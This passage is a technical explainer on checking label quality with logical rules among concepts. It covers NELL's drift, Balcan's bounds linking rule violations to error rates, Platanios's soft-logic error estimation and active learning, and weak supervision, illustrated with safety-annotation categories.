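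Agreement works best if the components make independent errors, but NELL's components sometimes made related errors. After NELL correctly accepted "cookies" as a baked good, the phrase learner picked up "X are enabled in", which appears in text about web browsers, and so proposed "persistent cookies", a kind of file that websites store on a computer. The spelling component gave a high probability to anything that ended in "cookies", so NELL accepted persistent cookies as a baked good.

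The rules slowed NELL's drift into error but did not stop it. In 67 days NELL recorded 242,453 items, an estimated 74% of them correct. Precision fell from 90% in the first third of the run to 71% in the second and 57% in the last. Carlson and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the easiest items coming first and partly to mistakes that led to further mistakes.

### Human corrections and the longer run

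During the first run, people did little more than approve or reject the inference rules that NELL proposed, which took a few minutes per batch. After the researchers noticed that a few categories were doing worse than the others, they began to spend a few minutes every two weeks looking for errors to correct. Carnegie Mellon University's *NELL*, a profile of the project from later in 2010, describes how the mistake about cookies set off a chain of errors among the baked goods.

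Corrections continued for years, increasingly from visitors to the project's website and its followers on Twitter. Mitchell and colleagues count 85,088 corrections over roughly the first five years, nearly all pointing out a wrong item. Each concept received only 2.4 corrections a month on average, but the total was far larger than the number of starting examples.

By July 2017 NELL had recorded about 117 million items, but it held only 3% of them with high confidence. To see whether its reading had improved, Mitchell and colleagues took 12 versions of NELL from different dates up to November 2016 and retrained each one on what it had recorded by then. They judged about 11,000 of the resulting predictions, leaving out any item that people had already corrected. Mean average precision, which is 1 if every prediction is correct and falls most when the errors are near the top of the ranking,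 rose over the years but stayed below 0.6. Every later version had both the rules and the corrections, so this result doesn't show how much either contributed.

Precision also varied widely between categories. It was above 95% for rivers and body parts, but below 50% for authors in machine learning. Many of the errors in that category were computer scientists from other fields, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest adding a rival category, such as authors in human-computer interaction. Another error would be harder to fix with exclusion rules. NELL learned to classify phrases ending in "layer", such as "cloud layer" and "defence layer", as sports team positions, and it had no easy way to detect that most of them are not.

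A learner of this kind can check whether its conclusions are consistent with each other, but it cannot directly observe whether they are true. Mitchell and colleagues therefore leave open under what conditions a learner that becomes more consistent must also become more correct.

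## When does the rate of broken rules reveal the true error rate?

NELL's success led Balcan and colleagues to study when a learner that breaks few rules must also be accurate. They prove that, under certain conditions, the share of records that break a rule is at least half the share that contain a mistake. Without those conditions, every record can contain a mistake and still break no rule.

### The unlabelled error rate

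In their model, each of L concepts has its own classifier, which answers yes or no for every item. The L answers for one item form a record. The true error rate is the probability that a random record has at least one wrong answer, so a record with one wrong answer counts the same as a record with four.

The unlabelled error rate is the probability that a random record is an illegal labelling. Balcan and Blum's *A Discriminative Model for Semi-Supervised Learning* used the term earlier for a measure of how unreasonable a classifier looks before anyone compares it with correct labels. Estimating the rate only requires counting the records that break a rule. If 147 of 1,000 random records do, the rate is probably between 12.5% and 17%.

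The share of records that break a rule can't exceed the true error rate, as long as correct records never break one. If 147 records break a rule, at least 147 contain a mistake.

It is harder to infer a low error rate from a low rate of broken rules, because wrong labels can still satisfy every rule. Suppose every answer in a dataset belongs to exactly one of four equally common categories: violence, self-harm, fraud and harassment. A classifier that labels every answer as violence only gets three-quarters of the records wrong but never breaks a rule.

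### Exactly one category

Theorem 2 of Balcan and colleagues rules out such cases with three conditions:

- Every item belongs to exactly one category.
- No category contains more than a third of the items, and no classifier says yes to more than a third of them.
- The errors are conditionally independent.

The unlabelled error rate is then at least half the true error rate. If 5% of records break a rule, between 5% and 10% contain a mistake.

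The proof depends on whether the record includes the correct category. If it does, any mistake must be an extra yes, which breaks the rule that exactly one category gets a yes. If it doesn't, the record satisfies the rule only when exactly one other classifier wrongly outputs yes.

Under the limit of one third, each classifier outputs yes for at most a third of the items. At least two thirds of the items lie outside its category, so its false-alarm rate is at most one half. When several independent events each have a probability of at most one half, the probability that exactly one of them happens is also at most one half. So at least half of the records with a miss are illegal, and all other faulty records are illegal too.

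A peculiar set of classifiers reaches this limit. There are three equally common categories, and each category's classifier always outputs no for items in that category and outputs yes or no with equal probability for all other items. Every record is then wrong, but half of them contain exactly one yes and so break no rule.

### Four categories with ordinary error rates

Ordinary mistakes are much easier to detect. Suppose the annotators of the four-category dataset answer a separate yes-or-no question for each category. They miss the correct category 10% of the time, and each of the other three has a 2% chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, a record is entirely correct with probability 0.9 × 0.98³, or 84.7%. Out of 10,000 records:

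| Record | Number | Breaks a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8,471 | No |
| No category | 941 | Yes |
| Two or more categories | 530 | Yes |
| One category, but the wrong one | 58 | No |

The true error rate is 15.3% and the unlabelled error rate is 14.7%, so about 96% of the faulty records break a rule. The 58 faulty records that break no rule each contain a miss and exactly one false alarm, a combination with probability 0.1 × 3 × 0.02 × 0.98², or about 0.6%.

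### When a miss brings its own false alarm

Now suppose that annotators still miss the correct category 10% of the time, but only because they mistake it for another one. An annotator who mistakes a self-harm answer for a violent one marks no for self-harm and yes for violence. The record has exactly one yes, so it breaks no rule. The same is true of every other mistake of this kind, so the unlabelled error rate is zero even though 10% of records are wrong.

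The error rates for the individual categories don't show this. If the confusions are spread evenly, each category has a false-alarm rate of 3.3%, because 75% of all answers belong in other categories and 2.5% of all answers are wrongly placed in this one. Independent errors with the same miss and false-alarm rates would make 17.8% of the records illegal.

Classifiers often confuse similar categories. *REGLAT at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a classifier for harmful content in Arabic that mistook 28 cases of harm to others for self-harm and 27 cases of self-harm for harm to others. Both kinds of content can mention injuries or weapons, and telling them apart often depends on who the target is. The independence assumption in Theorem 2 does not allow for this, because it requires a self-harm classifier to raise false alarms as often on fraud as on violence.

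With some annotation forms, an annotator who confuses two categories still produces a record that breaks no rules. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), a safety dataset with images, assigned each image a single harm category from a list of 15. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) required annotators to choose one primary category for each harmful video and let them add a second. When a form accepts only one choice, as with the single outcome label for answers to harmful requests, an "exactly one" rule can't be broken. The theorem is useful only if the form has a separate question for each category.

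### Why "at most one" is harder

Safety data usually includes harmless answers, which belong to no harm category, so the rule becomes "at most one category". A classifier that outputs "no" for every category never breaks this rule, even if 80% of the answers belong to a category and it gets all of them wrong.

Errors are also harder to detect when the classifiers are less extreme. Suppose each of the four categories contains 20% of the answers and the remaining 20% are harmless, with the same miss and false-alarm rates as before and independent errors. The true error rate is 13.8%, but only 4.3% of records break a rule. The check detects about 31% of the faulty records instead of 96%, mostly because a record with a missed category looks like a harmless answer.

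Theorem 4 deals with this by limiting how often a classifier may output yes or no. It applies when at least 80% of items belong to a category and no category has more than 20% of items. It considers only plausible classifiers, which leave hardly more items without a category than truly have none and output yes for any one category on hardly more than 20% of items. The four-category labels above would fail the first condition, since 26% of the records have no category but only 20% of the answers are harmless. The extra 6 percentage points show that annotators are missing categories, but they don't identify the affected records, and detecting them requires knowing the true share of harmless answers.

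The theorem shows that a plausible classifier with a true error rate of at least ε has an unlabelled error rate of at least a constant times ε². If most of its errors were misses, the classifier would leave too many items without a category to be plausible, so it must also raise false alarms. The bound uses ε² because the proof relies on records with two false alarms, and the probability of two together shrinks with the square of the false-alarm rate.

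The constant is so small that, with the figures in the proof, a true error rate of 10% guarantees only about one illegal record in 13 million. This is a worst-case minimum, and the actual share can be far higher, as the 4.3% above shows. But a developer cannot infer from a low violation rate that few labels are wrong.

### Any mixture of exclusion and subsumption

Most sets of concepts are not simple lists of rival categories. Balcan and colleagues therefore extend the analysis to any network of exclusion and subsumption rules, under four conditions:

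1. Every concept applies to at least a share α of the items, and does not apply to at least a share α.
2. Every concept appears in at least one rule.
3. For every rule, each of the three combinations it allows occurs in at least a share α₂ of the items.
4. The classifiers are only weakly dependent, to a degree measured by a number λ.

Condition 3 excludes near-synonyms and near-opposites. "Athlete implies person" satisfies it if the data include enough athletes, people who aren't athletes, and things that aren't people. If nearly every person in the data were an athlete, the two concepts would be near-synonyms.

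Condition 4 replaces full independence with a weaker requirement. Whatever one classifier outputs for an item, the probability of any given output from a linked classifier must be at least λ times what it would otherwise be. Full independence corresponds to λ = 1. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a classifier for self-harm instructions normally catches 90% of them. It must then catch at least 45% of the instructions in answers where the self-harm classifier has failed. If coded slang makes both classifiers fail on exactly the same answers, the instructions classifier catches none of the instructions in those answers, so λ is zero.

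The condition is modelled on one in Abney's *Bootstrapping* (2002). *Fast Co-Training under Weak Dependence via Stream-Based Active Learning* (Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses a version for two classifiers that judge the same concept from different pieces of information, which are independent with probability λ and can otherwise be related in any way. If the classifiers disagree on less than a share ε of items, their error rate is below 4ε/λ, unless they give nearly everything the same label or have yes and no reversed. Disagreement below 1% therefore limits the error to 4% if λ is 1, but only to 40% if λ is 0.1. According to the paper, λ is usually very small in practice.

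In a simplified setting, a classifier could learn from rules without any correct labels. Suppose that, for each concept, the texts fall into a few groups that are entirely yes or entirely no. For example, one group might contain openings that say "I can't help with that", and another might contain passages that list steps for self-harm. If two common groups never appear in the same answer, and an exclusion rule links their concepts, the learner marks both as yes. Conditions 3 and 4 guarantee that every permitted combination will eventually appear, so a combination missing from a large sample must be the one the rule forbids. Halving λ quadruples the sample this method needs.

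### Tightness

Each kind of rule exposes only some errors. Exclusion rules expose false alarms, while subsumption rules expose false alarms on the narrower concept and misses on the broader one. Neither exposes a miss on a narrow concept, so in the example with four labels on one answer, overlooking self-harm instructions broke no rule.

Balcan and colleagues find such misses with a measure called tightness, which adds up how often a classifier gives the answers that the rules restrict. It counts the share of yes answers for a concept that appears in an exclusion rule or on the narrow side of a subsumption rule, and the share of no answers for a concept that appears only on the broad side of a subsumption rule.

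In the four-label example, tightness is the sum of the shares of answers marked as self-harm content, marked as instructions, marked as full refusals, and not marked unsafe. Suppose the correct shares are 10%, 5%, 20% and 70%, which add up to 1.05. An annotator who overlooks two in every five sets of instructions marks only 3% of answers as instructions. These omissions break no rule, but they lower tightness to 1.03.

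The learner picks the classifier with the highest tightness among those that break no rule and label each concept as present between α and 1 − α of the time. It needs the rules as well as the tightness criterion because false alarms on instructions would also raise the tightness, and only the rules limit them.

According to Theorem 7, if a classifier in this range has a true error rate of at least ε, then either its unlabelled error rate is at least αα₂λ²ε/(4L) or its tightness is at least ε/2 below that of the correct labels. With four concepts (L = 4), α and α₂ both at 5%, λ at 0.5 and a true error rate of 10%, the classifier either breaks a rule in at least about 4 records per million or has a tightness at least 0.05 below that of the correct labels. Under Theorem 2, the same error rate would guarantee 50,000 rule-breaking records per million.

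A learner does not need to know the tightness of the correct labels. A perfectly correct classifier is assumed to be among the candidates, so the selected classifier must be at least as tight as the correct labels. An auditor with one fixed set of human labels has no such candidates and would need a carefully relabelled sample to learn how common each concept is.

Balcan and colleagues also analyse an idealised version of NELL's method, in which each classifier starts with no false alarms and the learner repeatedly broadens it, rejecting any extension that breaks an exclusion rule. They show that the classifiers stay free of false alarms if every bad extension is wrong by a clear margin. They do not settle what happens when an extension is only slightly wrong, which matters because semantic drift can begin with a few bad names.

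A correct rule can also be nearly useless if wrong answers seldom break it. *Cross-Task Knowledge-Constrained Self Training* (Daumé, 2009) trained a program to find names in text, then retrained it on those of its outputs that satisfied rules about grammar. The program's F-score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 50.8 to 54.5 with a rule that names must lie inside noun phrases, to 58.1 with a rule that every proper noun must belong to a name, and to 58.9 with both. Daumé's measure of how seldom the program's outputs satisfied a rule by accident gave the same ranking.

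### What the conditions would ask of human annotators

These theorems are about classifiers. Applying them to people is an inference, and the independence condition is probably the hardest to meet.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides annotation errors into those caused by a difficult item, by an annotator's stable tendencies, and by temporary circumstances such as tiredness. When one annotator handles every question about an answer, all three can affect every label in the record. Giving each question to a different annotator would remove much of the shared error from tendencies and tiredness, but a confusing answer would still affect all the labels.

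Separate annotators would matter most for the label "safe". A developer could add "safe" as its own question, which would change the rule from "at most one category" to "exactly one", so a record with no yes would break the rule again. But a person who overlooks self-harm will naturally mark the answer safe. The record then has two wrong labels, a missed "self-harm" and a false "safe", but it still has exactly one yes and breaks no rule. The extra question would help much more if someone else answered it.

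Some evidence from AI graders suggests that separating the questions reduces shared errors without removing them. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had language models score essays on several qualities. When a model gave the scores together, they tended to reflect its overall impression of the essay, which is known as a halo effect. Asking for each score separately cut the effect in half. Trained human raters show the effect too, and Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the models were worse.

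Using different judges doesn't guarantee independent errors either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine AI judges overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family or prompt style did not eliminate the shared errors. These judges all answered the same question, so the figures don't directly measure dependence between different concepts, but they suggest that a λ close to 1 is optimistic.

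A developer who wrongly assumes independence can be very confident in a wrong answer. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove this for a related kind of quality control where reviewers repeatedly check whether a label is right. If the reviewers share a lasting bias towards the wrong label, a method that treats their verdicts as independent can become arbitrarily certain of that label. They recommend sometimes asking for a fresh label instead of another review of the old one.

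The limits on category size would restrict which answers the annotators see. In ordinary chatbot traffic most answers are presumably harmless, so "safe" would far exceed a third of the records, and the share with no harm category would far exceed the 20% that Theorem 4 allows. Datasets built around harmful content come closer to meeting the limits. In SafeAtlas-VL, 15% of requests and 19% of responses are safe. If safe answers dominate, an annotator could mark nearly everything safe. Those records would break no rules and would mostly be correct, but the few wrong ones would be the harmful answers.

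Rare concepts also weaken the guarantee for general rules. The radicalization class in SafeAtlas-VL accounts for only 0.59% of requests. If α and α₂ were both 0.59% instead of 5%, the minimum in the Theorem 7 example would fall from 4 illegal records per million to about 0.056 per million.

Many safety datasets also let categories overlap. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney et al., 2025) allows several risk categories for the same item, so a record with both "violence" and "threat" can be correct. Theorems 2 and 4 do not apply to such labels. Theorem 7 could apply if every label appears in some rule, and subsumption rules such as "threat implies unsafe" would be enough to meet that condition.

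A developer could test the independence condition by having experts relabel a random sample. Among the answers where the self-harm label was wrong, the developer could count how often the instructions label was right and compare that with its usual accuracy. The same sample would show the true error rate directly, so counting broken rules would be most useful for later batches. If 15% of the sampled records were faulty and 10% broke a rule, a new batch in which 20% broke a rule would probably have about 30% faulty records. That estimate holds only while annotators keep making the same mix of mistakes. If they began to confuse two categories more often, the true error rate would rise, but the number of broken rules might not change.

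## How can one tell which label or classifier is at fault?

A violation shows that at least one label is wrong, but correcting the record requires knowing which one. Suppose an answer is labeled "yes" both for giving self-harm instructions (I) and for being a full refusal (R). Suppose also that a "yes" for I is wrong 5% of the time, a "yes" for R is wrong 20% of the time, and the errors are independent. Before the violation is taken into account, there is a 4% chance that only I is wrong, a 19% chance that only R is wrong, and a 1% chance that both are. The violation rules out the remaining 76%, in which both are right, so the probability that R is wrong rises to 20/24, or 83%, and the probability that I is wrong rises to 5/24, or 21%.

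Developers rarely know these error rates in advance. The 2017 paper in which Platanios and colleagues defined exclusion and subsumption also presents a method for estimating the error rates without any labels known to be correct. The method uses the agreement among sources and the rules among concepts to infer the true labels and each source's error rate at the same time.

### Rules about errors

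The method works best when several sources predict each concept. In the paper, these sources are classifiers. For a given item and concept, p is one source's prediction, t is the unknown true label, and e stands for "this source is wrong". The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and → means "implies".

| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, source right | p ∧ ¬e → t; ¬p ∧ ¬e → ¬t | If the source is right, the truth matches its prediction |
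| Ensemble, source wrong | p ∧ e → ¬t; ¬p ∧ e → t | If the source is wrong, the truth is the opposite |
| Exclusion of A and B | p(A) ∧ t(B) → e(A) | If B is true and the source predicts A, the source is wrong about A |
| Subsumption of B under A | ¬p(A) ∧ t(B) → e(A) | If the narrower B is true and the source rejects A, the source is wrong about A |

The ensemble rules work like a majority vote in which sources with lower error rates have more weight. Exclusion and subsumption rules compare a source's prediction about one concept with the inferred truth about another, which depends on all the sources for that other concept. If three reliable sources find self-harm instructions in an answer, this is evidence against the source that marked the answer as a full refusal.

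### Soft truth values

Predictions are often probabilities, and a source's error rate is a fraction, so the method uses probabilistic soft logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic* (Bach, Broecheler and colleagues, 2015) describes this system. "Not P" has the value 1 − P, and "P and Q" has the value P + Q − 1, or 0 if that is negative. A rule is fully satisfied if its right side is at least as true as its left side. Otherwise, the difference between their truth values is the rule's distance to satisfaction.

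Suppose a source gives "full refusal" a probability of 0.9, the inferred truth of "self-harm instructions" is 0.8, and the source's assumed error rate is 0.1. The left side of the exclusion rule is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7, and the right side is 0.1, so the distance is 0.6.

The program searches for the truth values and error rates that minimize the weighted sum of all such distances. It could remove the 0.6 by raising the source's error rate to 0.7. But each source has a single error rate per concept for all items, so the higher rate would fit badly on the thousands of other answers where the source agrees with the rest. The program could instead lower the truth value of "self-harm instructions" to 0.2, but this would conflict with the sources that found instructions. It assigns most of the blame according to whichever combination of changes gives the smallest weighted sum.

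Soft values also make the calculation practical. Finding the best set of strict yes-or-no values is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. With soft values the problem is convex, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. Platanios and colleagues needed about 10 minutes on a 2013 laptop for their largest dataset, compared with about 100 for the second-best method. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) describes a later extension that lets developers train neural networks together with such rules.

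### The mirror-image problem

If three sources all label an answer unsafe, the answer may be unsafe and all three right, or it may be safe and all three wrong. The same ambiguity affects the whole dataset, because the ensemble rules fit equally well if every inferred truth t becomes 1 − t and every error rate e becomes 1 − e. For example, the rules fit equally well whether the sources are right 95% of the time or the true labels are reversed and the sources are wrong 95% of the time.

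Exclusion and subsumption rules can help because they don't have this symmetry. In the earlier dataset with four equally common categories, sources miss 10% of the true cases and raise false alarms on 2% of the rest, so the violence source has an overall error rate of 4%. Among 10,000 answers, it wrongly marks 50 self-harm answers as violent. Under the rule that violence excludes self-harm, each of these adds 0.96 to the distance, for a total of 48. In the mirror image, the source's error rate is 96% and every answer that isn't about self-harm counts as self-harm. The rule then applies to 2,350 answers, each adding 0.04, for a total of 94. The true solution therefore fits this rule better, although the mirror image can fit better when concepts are rare.

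Soft logic has another difficulty because its optimization problem is convex, so the midpoint between two equally good solutions is at least as good as either. The midpoint between a solution and its mirror image sets every truth value and every error rate to 0.5. These values satisfy all the ensemble, exclusion and subsumption rules but give no information about any label.

Platanios and colleagues therefore add two rules, p → t and ¬p → ¬t, which express the belief that sources are usually right. With these rules, both the mirror image and the midpoint fit worse. They suggest giving the belief rules less weight than the others, but with too little weight, the midpoint will still fit better than the true labels. If every source is wrong on 10% of items, for example, the belief rules need more than a quarter of the weight of the ensemble rules to prevent this. A peer reviewer of the paper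 for the NIPS 2017 conference asked how the weights had been set.

The belief can also be false. *Learning from Imperfect Annotations* (Platanios, Al-Shedivat and colleagues, 2020) treats human annotators as the sources and starts from their majority vote to avoid the mirror image. In one of the paper's datasets, annotators judged whether a sentence states that one medical term causes another. With up to five annotations per sentence, the majority vote was right 24% of the time and the paper's method 31%. If these are ordinary accuracies on a yes-or-no question, reversing every majority vote would have given the right answer 76% of the time. The annotators had presumably understood the question differently from whoever wrote the reference labels, so their majority vote started the method near the mirror image.

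### Tests on noun phrases

Platanios and colleagues tested the 2017 method on 553,940 noun phrases that six of NELL's classifiers had labelled, although not every classifier labelled every phrase. The NELL-7 test used seven mutually exclusive categories, such as bird, fish and city. The NELL-11 test used eleven and added subsumption rules. The researchers used the correct labels only to measure the results.

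| | New method | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| NELL-7: deviation of error estimates | 0.152 | 0.229 |
| NELL-11: deviation of error estimates | 0.180 | 0.291 |
| NELL-7: label quality | 0.508 | 0.452 |
| NELL-11: label quality | 0.615 | 0.477 |

The deviation of 0.152 appears to be a total across the six classifiers, which would make it consistent with the paper's abstract, where the estimates are described as within a few percent of the truth. The paper calls this measure a "mean absolute deviation" but defines it as a sum over the classifiers, averaged over the categories. The paper's results for ranking the classifiers from best to worst support this reading. One rival's rankings deviated by 12.0, which can't be an average per classifier, because six classifiers can be out of place by at most three positions on average. Divided by six, the new method's deviations are about 2.5 percentage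 points per classifier on NELL-7 and 3 on NELL-11, compared with 3.8 and 4.9 for the best rivals.

The rankings also show how well the method can identify the worst classifier. A random ordering of six classifiers would have an expected deviation of 11.7. The new method's deviation was 3.71 on NELL-7 and 4.77 on NELL-11, compared with 5.03 and 5.14 for the best rival. Its rankings were therefore much better than chance but still had errors, and its advantage on NELL-11 was small.

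Label quality in the table is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every true member of a category ranks above every non-member. The scores of 0.508 and 0.615 are far below 1. A developer could know each source's error rate to within three points and still often not know which individual labels are wrong.

The paper doesn't report NELL-7 or NELL-11 results without the logical rules, so it is also unclear how much of the improvement came from them. In a separate test on 15 NELL categories without rules among them, the new method's error estimates were only slightly better than those of the best competing method (a deviation of 0.0037 against 0.0042), which suggests that the rules mattered. Its label quality in that test was 0.965, below the 0.999 of a simple majority vote. A NIPS reviewer suggested that the method might do better than earlier ones partly because it uses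 the classifiers' probabilities, while the earlier ones round them to yes or no. The reviewer still considered the question open after the researchers replied.

The same reviewer asked whether false positives and false negatives should have separate error rates. This would matter a great deal for rare safety concepts. Suppose 5% of answers contain self-harm instructions. The method would treat an annotator who misses all of them as equally reliable as one who finds them all but wrongly flags 5.3% of the other answers, because both mislabel about 5% of answers overall.

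### Which label to request next

If the inferred labels are still uncertain, a developer can ask people for more labels. *Active Learning amidst Logical Knowledge* (Platanios, Kapoor and Horvitz, 2017) studies how to choose the most useful label to request when logical rules connect the labels. The usual method, uncertainty sampling, selects the label whose probability is closest to 0.5, without considering what the answer would imply about other labels.

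The number of labels that a question settles is easy to calculate for the earlier example with four labels on one answer, where I implies S (self-harm content), S implies U (unsafe), and I excludes R. Suppose 30% of answers are unsafe, 10% have self-harm content, 5% give instructions and 20% are full refusals:

| Question | Labels settled by "yes" | Labels settled by "no" | Expected number settled |
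|---|---|---|---|
| Is it unsafe? | U | U, S, I | 2.4 |
| Does it have self-harm content? | S, U | S, I | 2.0 |
| Is it a full refusal? | R, I | R | 1.2 |
| Does it give instructions? | I, S, U, R | I | 1.15 |

Asking whether the answer contains instructions settles which label or classifier is at fault if the reply is yes, but that happens only one time in 20. The order of the questions would change for an answer that a classifier already rates as likely to contain instructions.

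With mutually exclusive categories, only a "yes" settles the other labels. Platanios and colleagues prove that, among the labels of a single item, the one with the highest probability of being "yes" gives the most information about the rest. Uncertainty sampling would make the same first choice for a single item, however, so the proof does not show which of several items to ask about. Compare two answers in the four-category dataset:

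- Answer 1 has probabilities of 0.95 for violence and 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01 for the other categories.
- Answer 2 has probabilities of 0.5 for violence and 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 for the others.

Asking whether the answer is violent settles 3.85 labels on average for answer 1 and 2.5 for answer 2. But most of the labels it settles for answer 1 were already nearly certain. Platanios and colleagues therefore propose a second score that adds up how surprising each settled label would be. In its simplest form, the surprise is 1 minus the probability of the outcome, so learning that answer 1 isn't fraud has a surprise of only 0.02. The expected total surprise is 0.14 for answer 1 and 0.75 for answer 2, so answer 2 is the better one to ask about.

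These scores were compared on eight datasets of images, sensor readings and noun phrases. On the six datasets with a single exclusion rule covering all their categories, choosing the most probable label reached near-perfect results in the fewest rounds, although it sometimes did worse than the surprise score at first. On the other two, which also had subsumption rules, both new scores beat uncertainty sampling. Using the rules to infer more labels after each answer improved results greatly, even when the questions were chosen at random.

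The results included labels people had supplied or the rules had filled in, so they partly measure how fast each method collects correct labels. The supplied labels also came from the datasets and counted as correct, but human annotators make mistakes, and filling in labels can hide them. If someone wrongly reports self-harm instructions in a harmless answer, the rules will also mark it as self-harm content and unsafe. The record then has three wrong labels and no violation. Independent answers to the questions about S and U might have exposed the mistake. Any later check that uses the same rules should therefore exclude the labels they filled in.

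### Annotators as sources

Platanios and colleagues mention crowdsourcing as a use for the error-estimation method, but they tested it only on classifiers, so applying it to oversight data is an extrapolation. Each annotator would be a source with a separate error rate for each question, so the same person could be reliable on refusals and unreliable on self-harm. Safety classifiers could also be sources. The program would estimate how likely each label is to be true, and the developer could recheck the labels that differ most from those estimates.

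Suppose annotator 1 marks an answer as a full refusal, while annotators 2 and 3 mark the same answer as containing self-harm instructions and a classifier agrees with them. A separate majority vote on each question would not detect the conflict. Under the exclusion rule, both labels can't be correct, so the refusal label would go near the top of the list. If annotator 1 often marks refusals that conflict with well-supported labels, their estimated error rate on the refusal question would rise, and their other refusal labels would become more suspect, even those that break no rule.

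Parts of this approach have precedents. *Multi-Label Annotation Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (Wei, Zeng and Yin, 2017) combines estimates of annotator reliability with dependencies among labels, but learns the dependencies from data instead of starting from logical rules. Platanios and colleagues (2020) found that training on 14 medical relations together raised accuracy on the "causes" relation from 31% to 36%. They also added two artificial annotators to each dataset, one always right and one always wrong, and their method ranked the first highest and the second lowest.

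In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) used real feedback data to estimate the reliability of 227 annotators from their agreement alone, without rules among concepts. The average reliability was 0.646, where 1 would mean that an annotator always identifies the inferred preference. Most of the annotators who scored below 0.4 had labelled very few comparisons, so these estimates were unstable. Estimating a separate error rate for every question would make this problem worse. Another dataset in the study did not identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each annotation's position in the record instead.

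A developer would also have to decide which suspicious labels to recheck first. A simple score could be the probability that a label is wrong times the harm the error could do, plus a bonus for other labels that the recheck would settle. *Active Multi-Label Crowd Consensus* (Tu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) chooses the item, the label and the worker together, favouring workers who are likely to be reliable on that item at low cost. *DALL* (2026) describes an earlier method by Bernhardt and colleagues that also takes into account how difficult an item is to relabel, since a second opinion on a very ambiguous answer may not resolve it.

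Some evidence suggests that a ranking made without correct labels can save human effort. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) ranked the majority verdicts of AI judges by risk, based on how uncertain the judges were, how far each judge departed from what the others' verdicts predicted, and how much the verdicts changed when the researchers altered the instructions or the order of the answers. On Chatbot Arena, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, 34% of all majority verdicts were wrong. If people had reviewed only the riskier half, 19.5% of the verdicts in the other half would still have been wrong.

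A hierarchy of concepts can also miss errors between closely related labels. *Adjudicator* (2025) describes a system in which several language-model agents correct labels using a knowledge graph, a network of concepts and their relations. With a clean graph, the system found 98% of the errors in its main test with no false alarms, but it missed 80% of the errors where the distance in the graph between the wrong label and the right one was zero.

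If sources make the same mistakes, even unlimited data may not determine their error rates. Suppose two annotators disagree on 10% of yes-or-no labels. Exactly one is wrong in each disagreement, so their error rates must add up to at least 10%. But both could be wrong on any number of the labels they agree on. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) makes the general point that, without conditional independence, the data only narrow the error rates to a range. Rules among concepts can narrow the range further, but only if the shared mistakes break some of those rules.

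The sample that experts relabel to test independence would help here too, because the method of Platanios and colleagues can use known labels alongside unknown ones. The sample would also show whether the annotators do better than chance on each question.

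## How does weak supervision use relations among labels?

Soft-logic error estimation works best with several sources for each concept, but human annotators are expensive. Weak supervision instead combines many cheap, unreliable sources, such as keyword searches, old classifiers and AI judges. Most weak supervision methods estimate a source's reliability from how often it agrees with other sources about the same label. A method from 2021 also uses logical relations between labels, so a vote for "husky" can count as evidence for "dog".

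### Labelling functions and the vote matrix

One common form of weak supervision grew out of programs that extract facts from scientific papers and news. The developers had databases and rules of thumb that could label examples, but the labels sometimes conflicted, so the developers ran these sources in a fixed order and kept the first label. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) proposed a better way to settle the conflicts. Each rule becomes a labelling function, a small program that votes for a label or abstains.

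The votes form a matrix with one row per item and one column per labelling function. A label model estimates each function's accuracy by searching for the values that would make the observed votes most probable. It uses these accuracies to turn each row into a probability, such as a 90% chance that a sentence describes a gene causing a disease. The developer then trains an ordinary classifier on these probabilities, and the classifier can also label items on which every function abstained. With the same rules, this method raised the F-score on three extraction tasks by an average of 2.34 points compared with the fixed order.

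Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017), in *Snorkel*, turned the idea into a complete software system. One of their labelling functions checks for the word "causes" between a chemical's name and a disease's name. It votes yes if the chemical comes first, votes no if the disease comes first, and abstains if the word is missing. In a user study, experts built models 2.8 times as fast with Snorkel as by hand, and the models performed 45.5% better on average than models trained on seven hours of hand labelling. Weighting the votes by each function's estimated accuracy, instead of equally, improved final performance by 5.81%.

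Data programming also lets users declare relations between labelling functions rather than between labels, such as that two functions are near-duplicates or that one usually corrects the other. The "exclusive" relation means only that two functions rarely vote on the same item. Declaring such relations raised the F-score by 2.3 points on a task of finding disease names, but they don't encode the rule that a full refusal can't contain self-harm instructions.

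### Recovering reliability without true labels

Under certain assumptions, three sources of labels are enough to measure each source's accuracy without any correct labels. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives a short derivation. The true label y and a source's vote v are each +1 for "unsafe" and −1 for "safe", so the product v × y is +1 when the source is right and −1 when it is wrong. The average of this product, a, is the source's reliability, which equals its accuracy minus its error rate. A source that is right 90% of the time has a reliability of 0.8, and one that guesses has a reliability of 0.

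Nobody can observe v × y, because y is unknown. But the product of two sources' votes is observable, and y drops out of it:

v₁ × v₂ = (v₁ × y) × (v₂ × y), because y × y = 1.

If the two sources make independent errors, and each has the same error rate on safe and unsafe answers, the average of this product is a₁ × a₂.

Suppose an AI judge, a safety classifier and a word filter all vote on the same answers:

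| Pair | Same vote | Different votes | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and classifier | 74% | 26% | 0.48 |
| Judge and filter | 66% | 34% | 0.32 |
| Classifier and filter | 62% | 38% | 0.24 |

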